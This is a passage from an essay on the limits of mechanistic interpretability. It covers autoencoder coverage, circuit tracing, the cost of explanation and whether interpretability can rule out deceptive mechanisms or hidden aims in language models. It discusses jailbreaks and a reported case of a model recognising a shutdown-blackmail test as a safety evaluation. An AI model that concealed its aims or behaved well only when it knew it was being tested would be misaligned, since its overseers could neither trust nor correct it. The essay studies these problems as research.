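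The third premise rests on an analogy that nobody has shown to hold. Even if the analogy holds, the conclusion applies only to detailed predictions, and rough ones are often enough. An ecologist who can't predict which tree will fill a gap in a forest may still be able to predict the forest's overall mix of species. Proponents of the argument accept this. They think robust predictions about AI will come from coarse models, such as those of game theory, and will be limited in scope.

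However, people can sometimes make coarse predictions from a system's internals. A programmer who reads the code that generates a chess program's legal moves can be sure that the program will never move a rook diagonally, even though nobody can foresee all its moves against an unknown opponent without playing the game. The programmer can be sure because every move has to pass through one part, which somebody designed for that purpose. A trained network may have no such part for the behaviour that people care about.

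The advice to run an agent in its exact environment is also hard to follow before release. Developers can't reproduce millions of users in a laboratory, and if a failure would be catastrophic, they can't wait for it to happen in real use. They have to test in a simplified setting and judge whether the results will carry over. A partial explanation can help with that judgement. For example, engineers who know that an airport scanner reads text would know to put written labels on some of the test bags.

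## What an incomplete explanation can rule out

Engineers who learn that an airport scanner reads text have found one weakness, but they don't know whether there are others. People who have to decide whether an AI system is safe often need that kind of knowledge about what is absent, such as whether a model has no hidden aim or whether no prompt will make it explain how to build a bomb. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Developers would have to know that no jailbreaks remained before they could say they had succeeded.

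Critics think that claims of this kind ask too much of an explanation:

1. Some decisions about safety depend on a claim that a model does not contain something, such as a mechanism for deceiving its developers.
2. To establish this by looking inside the model, researchers have to understand every part where the mechanism could be.
3. Their explanations always leave some of a large model out.
4. The mechanism could be in the part they leave out.
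5. So their explanations can't establish the claim.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, gives the best-known version. Of any search for circuits that produce deception, he asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?", and whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model would be enough. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable, because a deceptive AI could easily say the right things but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. (He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.)

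In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the parts of a model an explanation leaves out are not a random sample, because summaries keep the general patterns and drop the rare cases. They quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who observed that people trying to explain something tend to look for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. If the omissions were random, an account of 95 per cent of the model would probably include most of the dangerous mechanisms. The fourth premise therefore depends on where an explanation's gaps are as well as how large they are.

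### How researchers measure coverage

Most measures of coverage come from work on sparse autoencoders. The simplest is the share of the variation in a model's activations, $x$, that the autoencoder's approximation of them, $\hat{x}$, captures:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. This treats all variation as equally important, although the model may ignore some of it. A second measure therefore puts the approximation back into the model, lets the model finish its computation, and checks how well it predicts text:

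$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\hat{x}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L}$$

Here $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\hat{x}}$ is its loss with the approximation in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when researchers set the activations to zero.

The second measure, loss recovered, can make an approximation look better than it is. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, about five-sixths of the way through the model. With the autoencoder's approximation in place, the loss recovered was 98.2 per cent, but GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its computing power.

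Both figures describe the same result. Setting a whole layer to zero damages a model so badly that almost any approximation looks good by comparison. In a hypothetical case where the normal loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12, recovering 98.2 per cent of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18. Because large models improve slowly, closing even a gap of 0.18 through training can take many times more computing power. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with training compute for this reason. The training-compute figure doesn't mean that the autoencoder captured a tenth of GPT-4's knowledge, and it concerns only one layer.

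All of these measures are averages over ordinary text, which is a serious limitation for anyone looking for something rare. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million and, when active, contributes as much as all the usual variation combined. An autoencoder that misses it entirely loses only 0.0001 per cent of the variance explained, so an account that scores 99.99 per cent could still omit such a mechanism.

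Even a perfect score wouldn't show that anyone understood the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reproduce every possible activation by giving each one its own feature, which would explain nothing. Useful autoencoders have to be sparse, and as *Methodological disaster zone* explains, the pressure to be sparse makes them lose information in practice. People also have to describe the features correctly. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a feature is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" gets a high score on an earlier automated test, although it also covers many cases where the feature is inactive.

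### Dark matter

Interpretability researchers call whatever their methods leave unexplained "dark matter", after the matter that astronomers can't see but whose gravity they can measure. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Would larger autoencoders get rid of it? Gao and colleagues found that their results fitted a curve better if they assumed that some error would remain however large the autoencoder became. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in three open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tried to predict it from the original activations with a linear formula, and split it into the part they could predict and the part they couldn't:

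$$x = \hat{x} + \text{linear error} + \text{nonlinear error}$$

The formula typically predicted about half of the error. This suggests that the autoencoders missed whole directions in the activations, some of which may be features that a larger dictionary would include. The other half, the nonlinear error, looks harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the nonlinear error alone, these reconstructed it less well and found features that were harder to interpret. The nonlinear error also damages the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't just harmless noise.

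Engels and colleagues also found that large and small autoencoders mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. A larger autoencoder reduces the error, but researchers can't assume that one autoencoder will capture what another missed. Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear part of the error. Choosing the active features for each input more slowly and carefully barely reduced it. Using the output of autoencoders from earlier layers reduced it more, but did not eliminate it.

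More recent work partly avoids reconstruction error by going back to neurons, which are the model's own parts and don't need to be reconstructed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and uses them to trace circuits from input to output. But researchers usually keep only the most active or influential neurons to make the account manageable, so it leaves out whatever the other neurons contribute.

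### Circuit tracing

The most ambitious attempt to follow a large model's computation while keeping track of what is missing is circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to imitate the output of the model's blocks of neurons using a few active features out of millions. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
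2. Put the transcoder in place of the neurons. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For a single prompt, add whatever the transcoder got wrong as "error nodes", and fix the attention heads' patterns as they were in the original model. The corrected version now gives exactly the same output as the original.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its activation multiplied by the weight between them, and draw the results as a graph.
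5. Remove the less important features, group similar ones together, and test the resulting story by changing the features in the original model.

The error nodes guarantee the exact match in the third step, so the match is not evidence of understanding. The uncorrected replacement model is a better guide to coverage. For a small model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The team had chosen prompts that the original answered correctly but without great confidence, so the test was harder than ordinary text. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for this model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, even with 30 million features.

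The fifth step leaves out more. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to a graph's important nodes comes from features rather than errors, and they count anything they have removed as an error. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the score falls as the graph becomes easier to read:

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
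| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku, a model then in commercial use. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues say that the method's graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

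Some of the failures occur because the method fixes the attention patterns, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that an attention head attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question by choosing 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the right option, but not how it determined which option was right.

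Ordinary graphs also omit inactive features, though their inactivity can be important. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To find out why the model confidently invented a fact about someone, researchers would need to know why those features were inactive. They can add such features to a graph by hand, but only if they already suspect which ones matter.

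The most worrying example for safety is a request for malicious software written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Ameisen and colleagues weren't surprised, because the transcoder had learned from more typical text. But people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write untypical text, so coverage may be worst for the requests that matter most to safety.

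Since then, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have replicated and extended the method in a joint project that Neuronpedia published. Arora and colleagues' result is a more basic challenge to the method's design. They found neurons just as sparse as autoencoder features, whereas transcoder features did much better than neurons in Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons. If neurons work as well, researchers can drop the replacement model and its errors, but they would still have to explain attention and decide which neurons to leave out.

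### When 20 descriptions all have to be right

Gaps matter more when a behaviour depends on many parts at once. Suppose it depends on 20 parts, and researchers describe each one correctly with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 descriptions are right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So in nearly two cases out of three, at least one description is wrong, although each is very likely to be right.

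But the errors may well not be independent. An accuracy of 0.95 means an average of one mistake per behaviour, and the answer depends on how the mistakes are spread:

| How mistakes are spread | Chance that all 20 descriptions are right |
|---|---|
| Every behaviour has exactly one | 0% |
| They are independent | 36% |
| 80% of behaviours are easy (each description is right with probability 0.99) and 20% are hard (0.79) | 66% |
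| The 20 descriptions are either all right or all wrong | 95% |

The third row is probably the most realistic, since autoencoders of different sizes fail on the same tokens. Its success rate of 66 per cent is much higher than in the independent case, but nearly all the successes are for easy behaviours. For a hard behaviour, the chance of getting all 20 descriptions right is less than 1 per cent. If the hard behaviours are also the unusual ones that worry people, clustering raises the average success rate but makes the explanation less useful for ruling out danger.

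Cammarata replies that researchers don't have to guess each description separately. In passages that thezvi quotes, he compares a network to a jigsaw or crossword, where each part you work out constrains the rest. As researchers describe more of the network, a wrong description should conflict with those around it, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. In the example, if such conflicts let researchers correct four out of five mistakes, each description is right with probability 0.99, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to 82 per cent.

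Ameisen and colleagues made an error that shows how this could work. From examples of text, they thought that one of Haiku's features responded to sums ending in 5. It actually responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 37 + 58. The team could check this by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most features have no such complete list of inputs, but someone who already understood the neighbouring features could probably have noticed that this one took its input only from sixes and nines.

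Agreement between descriptions is weaker evidence if the descriptions share a source of error. An AI system that describes every neuron may make the same kind of mistake each time, and those mistakes may be consistent with one another. The small XOR network had two complete sets of descriptions, each internally consistent, and researchers could tell them apart only by intervening on the network. So cross-checking helps most when researchers also test the descriptions by changing the network.

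### Harmless parts in combination

Nanda has a different worry, which remains even if every description is right. In a deliberately silly example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. A list of what each neuron does on its own doesn't show what neurons do in combination. Even GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, which nobody can check one by one, let alone the larger groups.

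Researchers may not have to search for suspicious combinations directly. A combination affects what a model does only if something later in the network responds to it. If one later neuron responds to pointed objects together with socks, that neuron is itself a part, and a complete map would describe it. Researchers could then look for suspicious parts that respond to combinations. This is similar in spirit to Cammarata's view that deception is a useful initial label for something with a finer structure, which people will have to find by looking.

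But this reply works only if the map is nearly complete, which is the point in dispute. Cammarata's preliminary audit left between 2 and 4 per cent of neuron poles unexplained. At that rate, a model with a million poles would have 20,000 to 40,000 places where such a reader could be. The response to a combination might also be spread over thousands of neurons, each of which contributes a little and looks harmless on its own. Or the model might write an intermediate result into its own text and read it back later, so the connection would be outside the network.

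### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Finding a problem in a model requires explaining much less of it than ruling one out does. Lindsey and colleagues found that before Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it often activates features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", and then writes a line that leads to one of them. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the features in one clear case, the ending changed, and that case was enough to show that Haiku can plan.

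But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or it may have planned using features that the transcoder missed, and the researchers couldn't tell which. The same uncertainty would be a safety problem if the question were whether a model was planning to deceive.

Searching for one labelled feature can miss a behaviour that is spread across several. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Instead, several narrower features were each active for some of the prompts, and larger transcoders tended to split them into even narrower ones. If a model's tendency to deceive is split in the same way, an inactive "deception" feature is weak evidence that the model is being honest.

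How much reassurance should a clean search give? Suppose someone thinks there is a probability $p$ that a model has a hidden aim, and that the search would find such an aim with probability $c$ if it existed. Ignoring false alarms, the probability of a hidden aim after the search finds nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 10 per cent and $c$ is 0.95, the probability falls to about 0.6 per cent. If $c$ is only 0.5, it falls to about 5 per cent. So an incomplete search can provide evidence that a hidden aim is absent, and the objection is wrong if it means that only complete understanding counts. However, explaining 95 per cent of a model makes $c$ 0.95 only if the aim is equally likely to be anywhere in the model and researchers would recognise it when they saw it. Developers could estimate $c$ by training hidden aims into test models and counting how many the search finds,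 but aims that arise by accident might be harder to spot.

Behavioural tests have the same weakness. If a model misbehaves only after a particular sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about six billion billion sequences to try. A commenter on Nanda's post argues that tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one if both give identical results on every test. The commenter adds that two models which behaved identically on every possible input would be equally safe, so the problem is the inputs that nobody tries. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

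Looking inside a model can reveal that it recognises a safety test, without proving anything about the rest of the model. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) describes how Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release with a tool that translates activations into English. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. The translated activations, however, included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected awareness of being tested more than 5 per cent of the time, though in most evaluations the model rarely mentioned it. This makes the model's good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. If the tool had found nothing, the model could still have been aware that it was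 being tested.

In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but doesn't expect anything else to guarantee it either. He favours using several imperfect methods that fail in different ways. Two methods that each miss 20 per cent of hidden aims would together miss only 4 per cent if their failures were independent, but still 20 per cent if they missed the same ones.

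A partial explanation can also support a firm negative claim. Compact proofs are one way to do this, though so far they give useful guarantees only for very small networks. Another commenter on Nanda's post proposes running only the part of the model that people understand. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1 per cent, along with any deception circuit hidden there. Someone replied that a reconstruction may carry unwanted information in the exact values of its features, and that many individually sensible rules might still combine into something dangerous. The proposal would also make the model less capable at the coverage researchers have reported. Reconstructing a single layer of GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, and a developer who ran only the understood part would have to reconstruct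 every layer.

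## What it costs and whether it can keep up

A developer who wanted to reconstruct every layer of a large model would have to pay for the work, and then pay again for the next model. This is the fifth worry on Kästner and Crook's list:

1. A full explanation of one large model takes a great deal of labour and computing power.
2. Developers replace their models every few months.
3. An explanation of one model doesn't carry over to the next.
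4. So researchers will finish explaining each model only after something else has replaced it.

The first premise covers labour and computing but leaves out a third obstacle, the inherent difficulty of searching a network for its circuits. Machines may take over the labour, and better hardware makes computing cheaper, but neither helps much if the search is hard enough. If search time doubles with every extra neuron, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more neurons in the same time.

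The conclusion also matters less if people keep using the old model. A hospital or an airport may run the same system for years, and nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

### Researchers' time

Many of the most detailed explanations are of models that were already old. The Distill group published its account of InceptionV1's curve detectors six years after the classifier came out, and the explanation of GPT-2's circuit for the Mary-and-John task came more than three years after the model. Studying the ten curve neurons took months. In March 2025, Anthropic said that a person needed a few hours to understand one of its circuit-tracing graphs, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

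The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters and about 1.33 million neurons. If ten neurons take three months, one person would need 33,000 years to explain them all. But the Distill group also sorted InceptionV1's early neurons into families, and spent only a few minutes each on many of them. At five minutes per neuron, the Gemma model would take one person about 55 working years. The estimates differ by a factor of 600 because they are based on different standards for explaining a neuron, and neither includes the time needed to explain the circuits that connect the neurons.

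An early online discussion roughly compared the cost of understanding a model with the cost of training it. Ten person-years of research on one image classifier, at $250,000 a year, come to $2.5 million, while training such a classifier cost about $50. That makes the model 50,000 times as expensive to understand as to train. The ratio is so high mainly because the classifier was so cheap to train. A developer that spends $100 million on training a language model could fund 400 person-years of research for the same sum.

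The more important question is how the computing needed for interpretability grows with the model. When developers increase a model's size and its training data in proportion, the computing needed for training grows with the square of the model's size. The computing needed to describe neurons one at a time grows only in proportion to their number, so it becomes a smaller share of the total. If researchers had to examine every pair of neurons, the computing needed would also grow with the square, and its share would stay about the same. Cammarata, as quoted by thezvi, is more optimistic. He says bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise.

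### Computing and storage

The best-documented example of the computing work required is *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The project trained more than 400 autoencoders, which learned over 30 million features in total, though many of these probably overlap. The collection covers every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

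Google DeepMind (2024) estimates that building the Gemma Scope autoencoders took over 20 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and about 15 per cent of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The second comparison is more informative because Gemma 2 9B is one of the three models the autoencoders describe. Together, the autoencoders have hundreds of billions of parameters, several times more than the three models combined.

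The team saved the models' activations to disk, since running the models again for each new autoencoder would have cost more. Gemma 2 9B represents a token as 3,584 numbers, each of which takes four bytes, so 8 billion tokens require

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

or 115 terabytes, for one position in one layer. The team recorded three positions in each of 42 layers, which multiplies this by 126. With the other models and some longer runs, the total was about 22 petabytes.

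*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, including the 27-billion-parameter model. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, this took about 110 petabytes of storage, five times as much as before, and required training over a trillion parameters.

Tools that follow features across layers require even more computing resources. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to its own layer and every later one, so a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ sets of output weights, or 351 sets for 26 layers and 1,953 for 62. McDougall and colleagues made the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square, but they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

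This spending produces dictionaries, but someone still has to describe the features and work out how they interact. A company that trains large models can clearly afford the dictionaries. But *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team had already made basic research on such tools a lower priority.

New dictionaries also appear fairly quickly. Gemma Scope came out about a month after Gemma 2, though the collection for Gemma 3 came nine months after that model. By June 2026, Neuronpedia listed autoencoders for Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, both credited to a single researcher, David Chanin. In November, Tigges and colleagues published their neuron study of a Qwen3.6 model. Tools for open models therefore roughly kept pace with releases in 2026, but nobody has a whole-system explanation for any of these models.

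### How hard it is to find a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the third cost mathematically. They define a circuit query as a request for a set of neurons with some stated property. A typical query supplies a network $M$, an input $x$ and a size limit $u$, and asks for a circuit $C$ such that

$$|C| \le u \quad \text{and} \quad C(x) = M(x)$$

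The circuit must have at most $u$ neurons and give the same answer as the whole network on a given input. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but finding one is harder because even a network of 100 neurons has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that this query is NP-complete. That places it among the hardest problems in a large family whose answers are quick to check. Nobody knows a method that solves such a problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. An NP-hard query is at least as difficult. Their results include these:

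| What the query asks for | On known inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the network's answer on its own | NP-complete | Complete for a class believed to be harder |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set whose activations, copied from another run, carry over that run's answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
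| A small set that overlaps every circuit sufficient for the behaviour | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, plus one neuron it can't lose | Tractable | Unknown |
| Neurons that fire for one set of inputs and not for another | Tractable | Unknown |

The hard queries remain intractable even when the network is shallow, and even when an approximate answer is enough, at least for the forms of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms. They also ruled out several kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally. These results don't by themselves exclude an efficient method that always finds a circuit at most, say, ten times the smallest size.

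The fifth query in the table is much easier. Suppose a network no longer gives its usual answer when all its neurons are removed. If someone removes them one at a time, in any order, at least one removal must change the usual answer. The neurons left just before that removal form a sufficient circuit, which is no longer sufficient without the neuron removed next. By repeatedly halving the range, someone can find such a point in a network of a million neurons with about 20 runs. But the circuit may still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that do nothing.

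Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal, and think ACDC is well suited to finding them. This would explain why automated methods often return circuits with superfluous parts, or circuits that stop matching the model on new inputs. Another relaxation, relevant to backup parts, is to test only a small set of suspected parts. Testing whether a behaviour survives every possible combination of removals is hard in general, but 20 suspected parts have only about a million combinations, however large the network is.

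All the hardness results concern the worst case, so they rule out only a method that is fast on every network someone could construct. Trained networks are a special group that may be easier to search. Satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, is also NP-complete, yet existing programs often solve large practical instances. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the NP-complete circuit queries into satisfiability problems and apply the techniques those programs use.

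They doubt that trained networks are generally easy cases, because existing methods have so often produced unfaithful or inconsistent circuits in experiments. This evidence is much weaker than the proofs, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. It is also unclear how often anyone needs the smallest circuit. The 26 heads found for the Mary-and-John task were informative without a proof that 25 would be too few. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a February 2026 paper that cites these results, aims for automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

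### From circuit search to research agents

Kästner and Crook expect automation to reduce the labour of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers first automated the search for the parts of a model involved in a task, but people still had to work out what those parts did. In 2023, an algorithm called ACDC searched about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small for those that explain how the model completes a span of years with a later year. It kept 68, all of which people had already found by hand.

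In the same year, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe neurons automatically. GPT-4's explanations were worse than human-written ones, and the method did poorly on larger models. OpenAI hoped the explanations would get better as AI did. Cammarata's recent audit of GPT-2 XL suggests that this hope was reasonable, though he used a looser standard.

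GPT-4 had only read examples, but later systems could run experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) describes a system that takes a question, such as what one unit in CLIP does, writes programs to test its hypotheses, and revises the hypotheses based on the results. The curve researchers had worked in much the same way. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the job among agents that propose hypotheses, separate a neuron's different meanings, and refine the descriptions against its activations. In three open models, its descriptions matched activations better than those from methods that make only one attempt.

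Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* predicts that developers will soon be able to improve interpretability at a predictable rate by using more computing power. Cammarata reports that neurons in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, look about as readable as those in smaller models. Hindustan Times said it was too early to tell whether the approach would scale to the leading models.

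The cost of describing every neuron in a model depends on how long an agent spends on each. If each neuron took ten minutes and cost $1, the largest Gemma 3 model would cost $1.33 million, and 1,000 agents working in parallel would finish in about nine days. At $10 per neuron, the total would be $13 million. These rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that agents could describe a model's neurons before the next model is released, though working out how the neurons interact could take far longer.

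### Who checks the agents

If AI systems both write and grade the descriptions, they might approve each other's mistakes. Goodfire's tests partly avoid this because they compare predictions with measured activations, so a lenient grader can't give a bad description a high score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five more ways to score descriptions, because there are too many features for people to interpret by hand.

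A good average score still leaves many errors. If 5 per cent of the descriptions for 1.33 million neurons are wrong, that is 66,500 errors. A person who inspected 400 descriptions at random could estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points, but wouldn't know which of the rest were wrong.

Having people check the description of every neuron may cost more than producing the descriptions. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) calculates the cost of human evaluation by multiplying the inputs per neuron, the raters per input and the price of each rating. Ten inputs, three raters and five cents a rating come to $1.50 per neuron, or $2 million for the Gemma model. Oikarinen also warns against relying too much on unreliable explanations.

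Checking the agents' descriptions matters more when the agents are copies of a model that its developers don't fully trust. A dishonest description would usually fail to predict activations, but one that was false only on rare inputs could pass. A dangerous mechanism may operate on those inputs.

### What carries over to the next model

Kästner and Crook direct their main theoretical reply at the third premise, that explanations don't transfer. They rely on Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it well. If there were a million possible mechanisms and each new demand ruled out half of those remaining, about one would be left after 20 demands. Systems that perform the same hard task efficiently should therefore work in similar ways. Kästner and Crook add that developers increasingly use similar architectures,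 which narrows the options further.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found an apparent counterexample to the contravariance principle. Some small networks that learn modular addition use the rotation method described earlier, but others take the midpoint between the two hands on the dial. To add 50 and 80, for example, a network places the hands at 70.1 and 328.1 degrees. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 19.1 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 38.2 degrees, the position of the right answer. Small changes in the network's design or starting weights could determine which method it learned. This result is weaker evidence against the principle than it seems, because modular addition is easy and the principle allows easy tasks to have many solutions.

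Language modelling is a hard task, so it is a better test of whether findings carry over from one model to another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models with different random starting weights. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently fired on the same inputs. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. Very little therefore carries over at the level of single neurons, even between models with the same design.

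Findings about algorithms carry over better than findings about individual components. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges and others followed several circuits through the training of models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads that performed a particular function sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and models of different sizes used similar algorithms. However, the models came from one family, and the tasks were simple ones that researchers already understood.

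The two findings are compatible. A researcher who knows how one model completes the Mary-and-John sentence may know what to look for in the next, but still has to find the parts and check that they do the same things. The Gemma work follows a similar pattern. For Gemma 3, a new generation of base models, McDougall and colleagues kept most of Gemma Scope's training method but trained new autoencoders. They adapted these autoencoders to Gemma 3's chat models, which developers make by training the base models further. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that future systems will probably be very different from current ones, so researchers should look for knowledge that applies beyond current models.

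### A simple model of the cost

Let $F$ be the cost of explaining the first model, $s$ the share of that cost that researchers save on each later model, and $n$ the number of models a year. The annual cost is

$$F + (n-1)(1-s)F$$

Suppose that $F$ is $10 million and a developer releases six models a year:

| Share saved on each later model | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | $60 million |
| 0.05 | $57.5 million |
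| 0.5 | $35 million |
| 0.9 | $15 million |

The second row is roughly what to expect if researchers can reuse only the descriptions of universal neurons, and the last might fit minor updates of the same model. But reuse isn't free, because an old description may be wrong for the new model. If checking a reused part costs a fraction $v$ of explaining it from scratch, the total becomes

$$F + (n-1)(1-s+sv)F$$

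With $s = 0.9$ and $v = 0.2$, the annual cost rises from $15 million to $24 million.

Time imposes a separate limit. If one team takes $T$ months to explain a model from scratch, and checking is free, it keeps up only if

$$(1-s)T \le \frac{12}{n}$$

If a team needs a year to explain a model and the developer releases a new one every two months, the team can keep up only if the share of its work that carries over from one model to the next, $s$, is at least 0.83. More teams or agents can lower the required share, but only for work they can do in parallel. A change of architecture could also make $s$ fall just when people most need an explanation.

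### Explanation as a condition of deployment

Kästner and Crook also suggest that the slowness of mechanistic interpretability may be an advantage. Governments could require some degree of mechanistic explanation before anyone deploys a consequential system that would be hard to withdraw, and the delay would give democratic institutions time to respond. Interpretability would then not have to match the pace of development, because developers would have to wait for the explanation.

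A rule like this could be worthwhile in a hospital or an airport, where a few months' delay may do less harm than an undiscovered fault. It would also give developers a reason to build systems that are easier to explain. But if delay is the aim, a fixed waiting period would provide it without the expense. Kästner and Crook's replies are also in some tension, because if automation and transfer make explanation fast, it will no longer slow deployment down.

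A rule requiring an explanation of the whole system might be impossible to meet. No current large model would qualify, so the rule would in effect ban such models wherever it applied. Some people would welcome that for weapons or critical infrastructure, but they would have to defend it as a ban, including the loss of any benefits the systems would have brought.

Kästner and Crook ask only for some degree of explanation, which makes the rule easier to meet, but also easier to meet in form only. A developer could submit millions of labelled features with a high average score. Heap and colleagues obtained similar scores from networks with random weights, so a regulator would learn little from such scores. The regulator could instead keep some unusual inputs secret and ask the developer to predict where the system will fail on them. Correct predictions would be much harder to fake, but a developer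 who could make them by some less demanding method would also pass.

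## Whether other methods serve the same purposes better

If less demanding methods can predict where a system will fail, developers may not need a whole-system explanation even if somebody could produce one. This objection has three premises. First, people want such explanations mostly for practical purposes, above all to find, predict and prevent dangerous behaviour. Second, other methods serve those purposes sooner and with fewer resources. Third, skilled researchers are scarce, so working on one approach leaves them less time for others. If all three premises are true, researchers should work on the other methods now and leave whole-system explanation for later, if they attempt it at all.

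Someone who just wants to know how a network works can ignore the objection, since a method that only predicts or controls behaviour doesn't provide that knowledge. Kästner and Crook hope for scientific benefits, but they also promise safer systems, and other methods are strong competitors for that purpose.

### The competing methods

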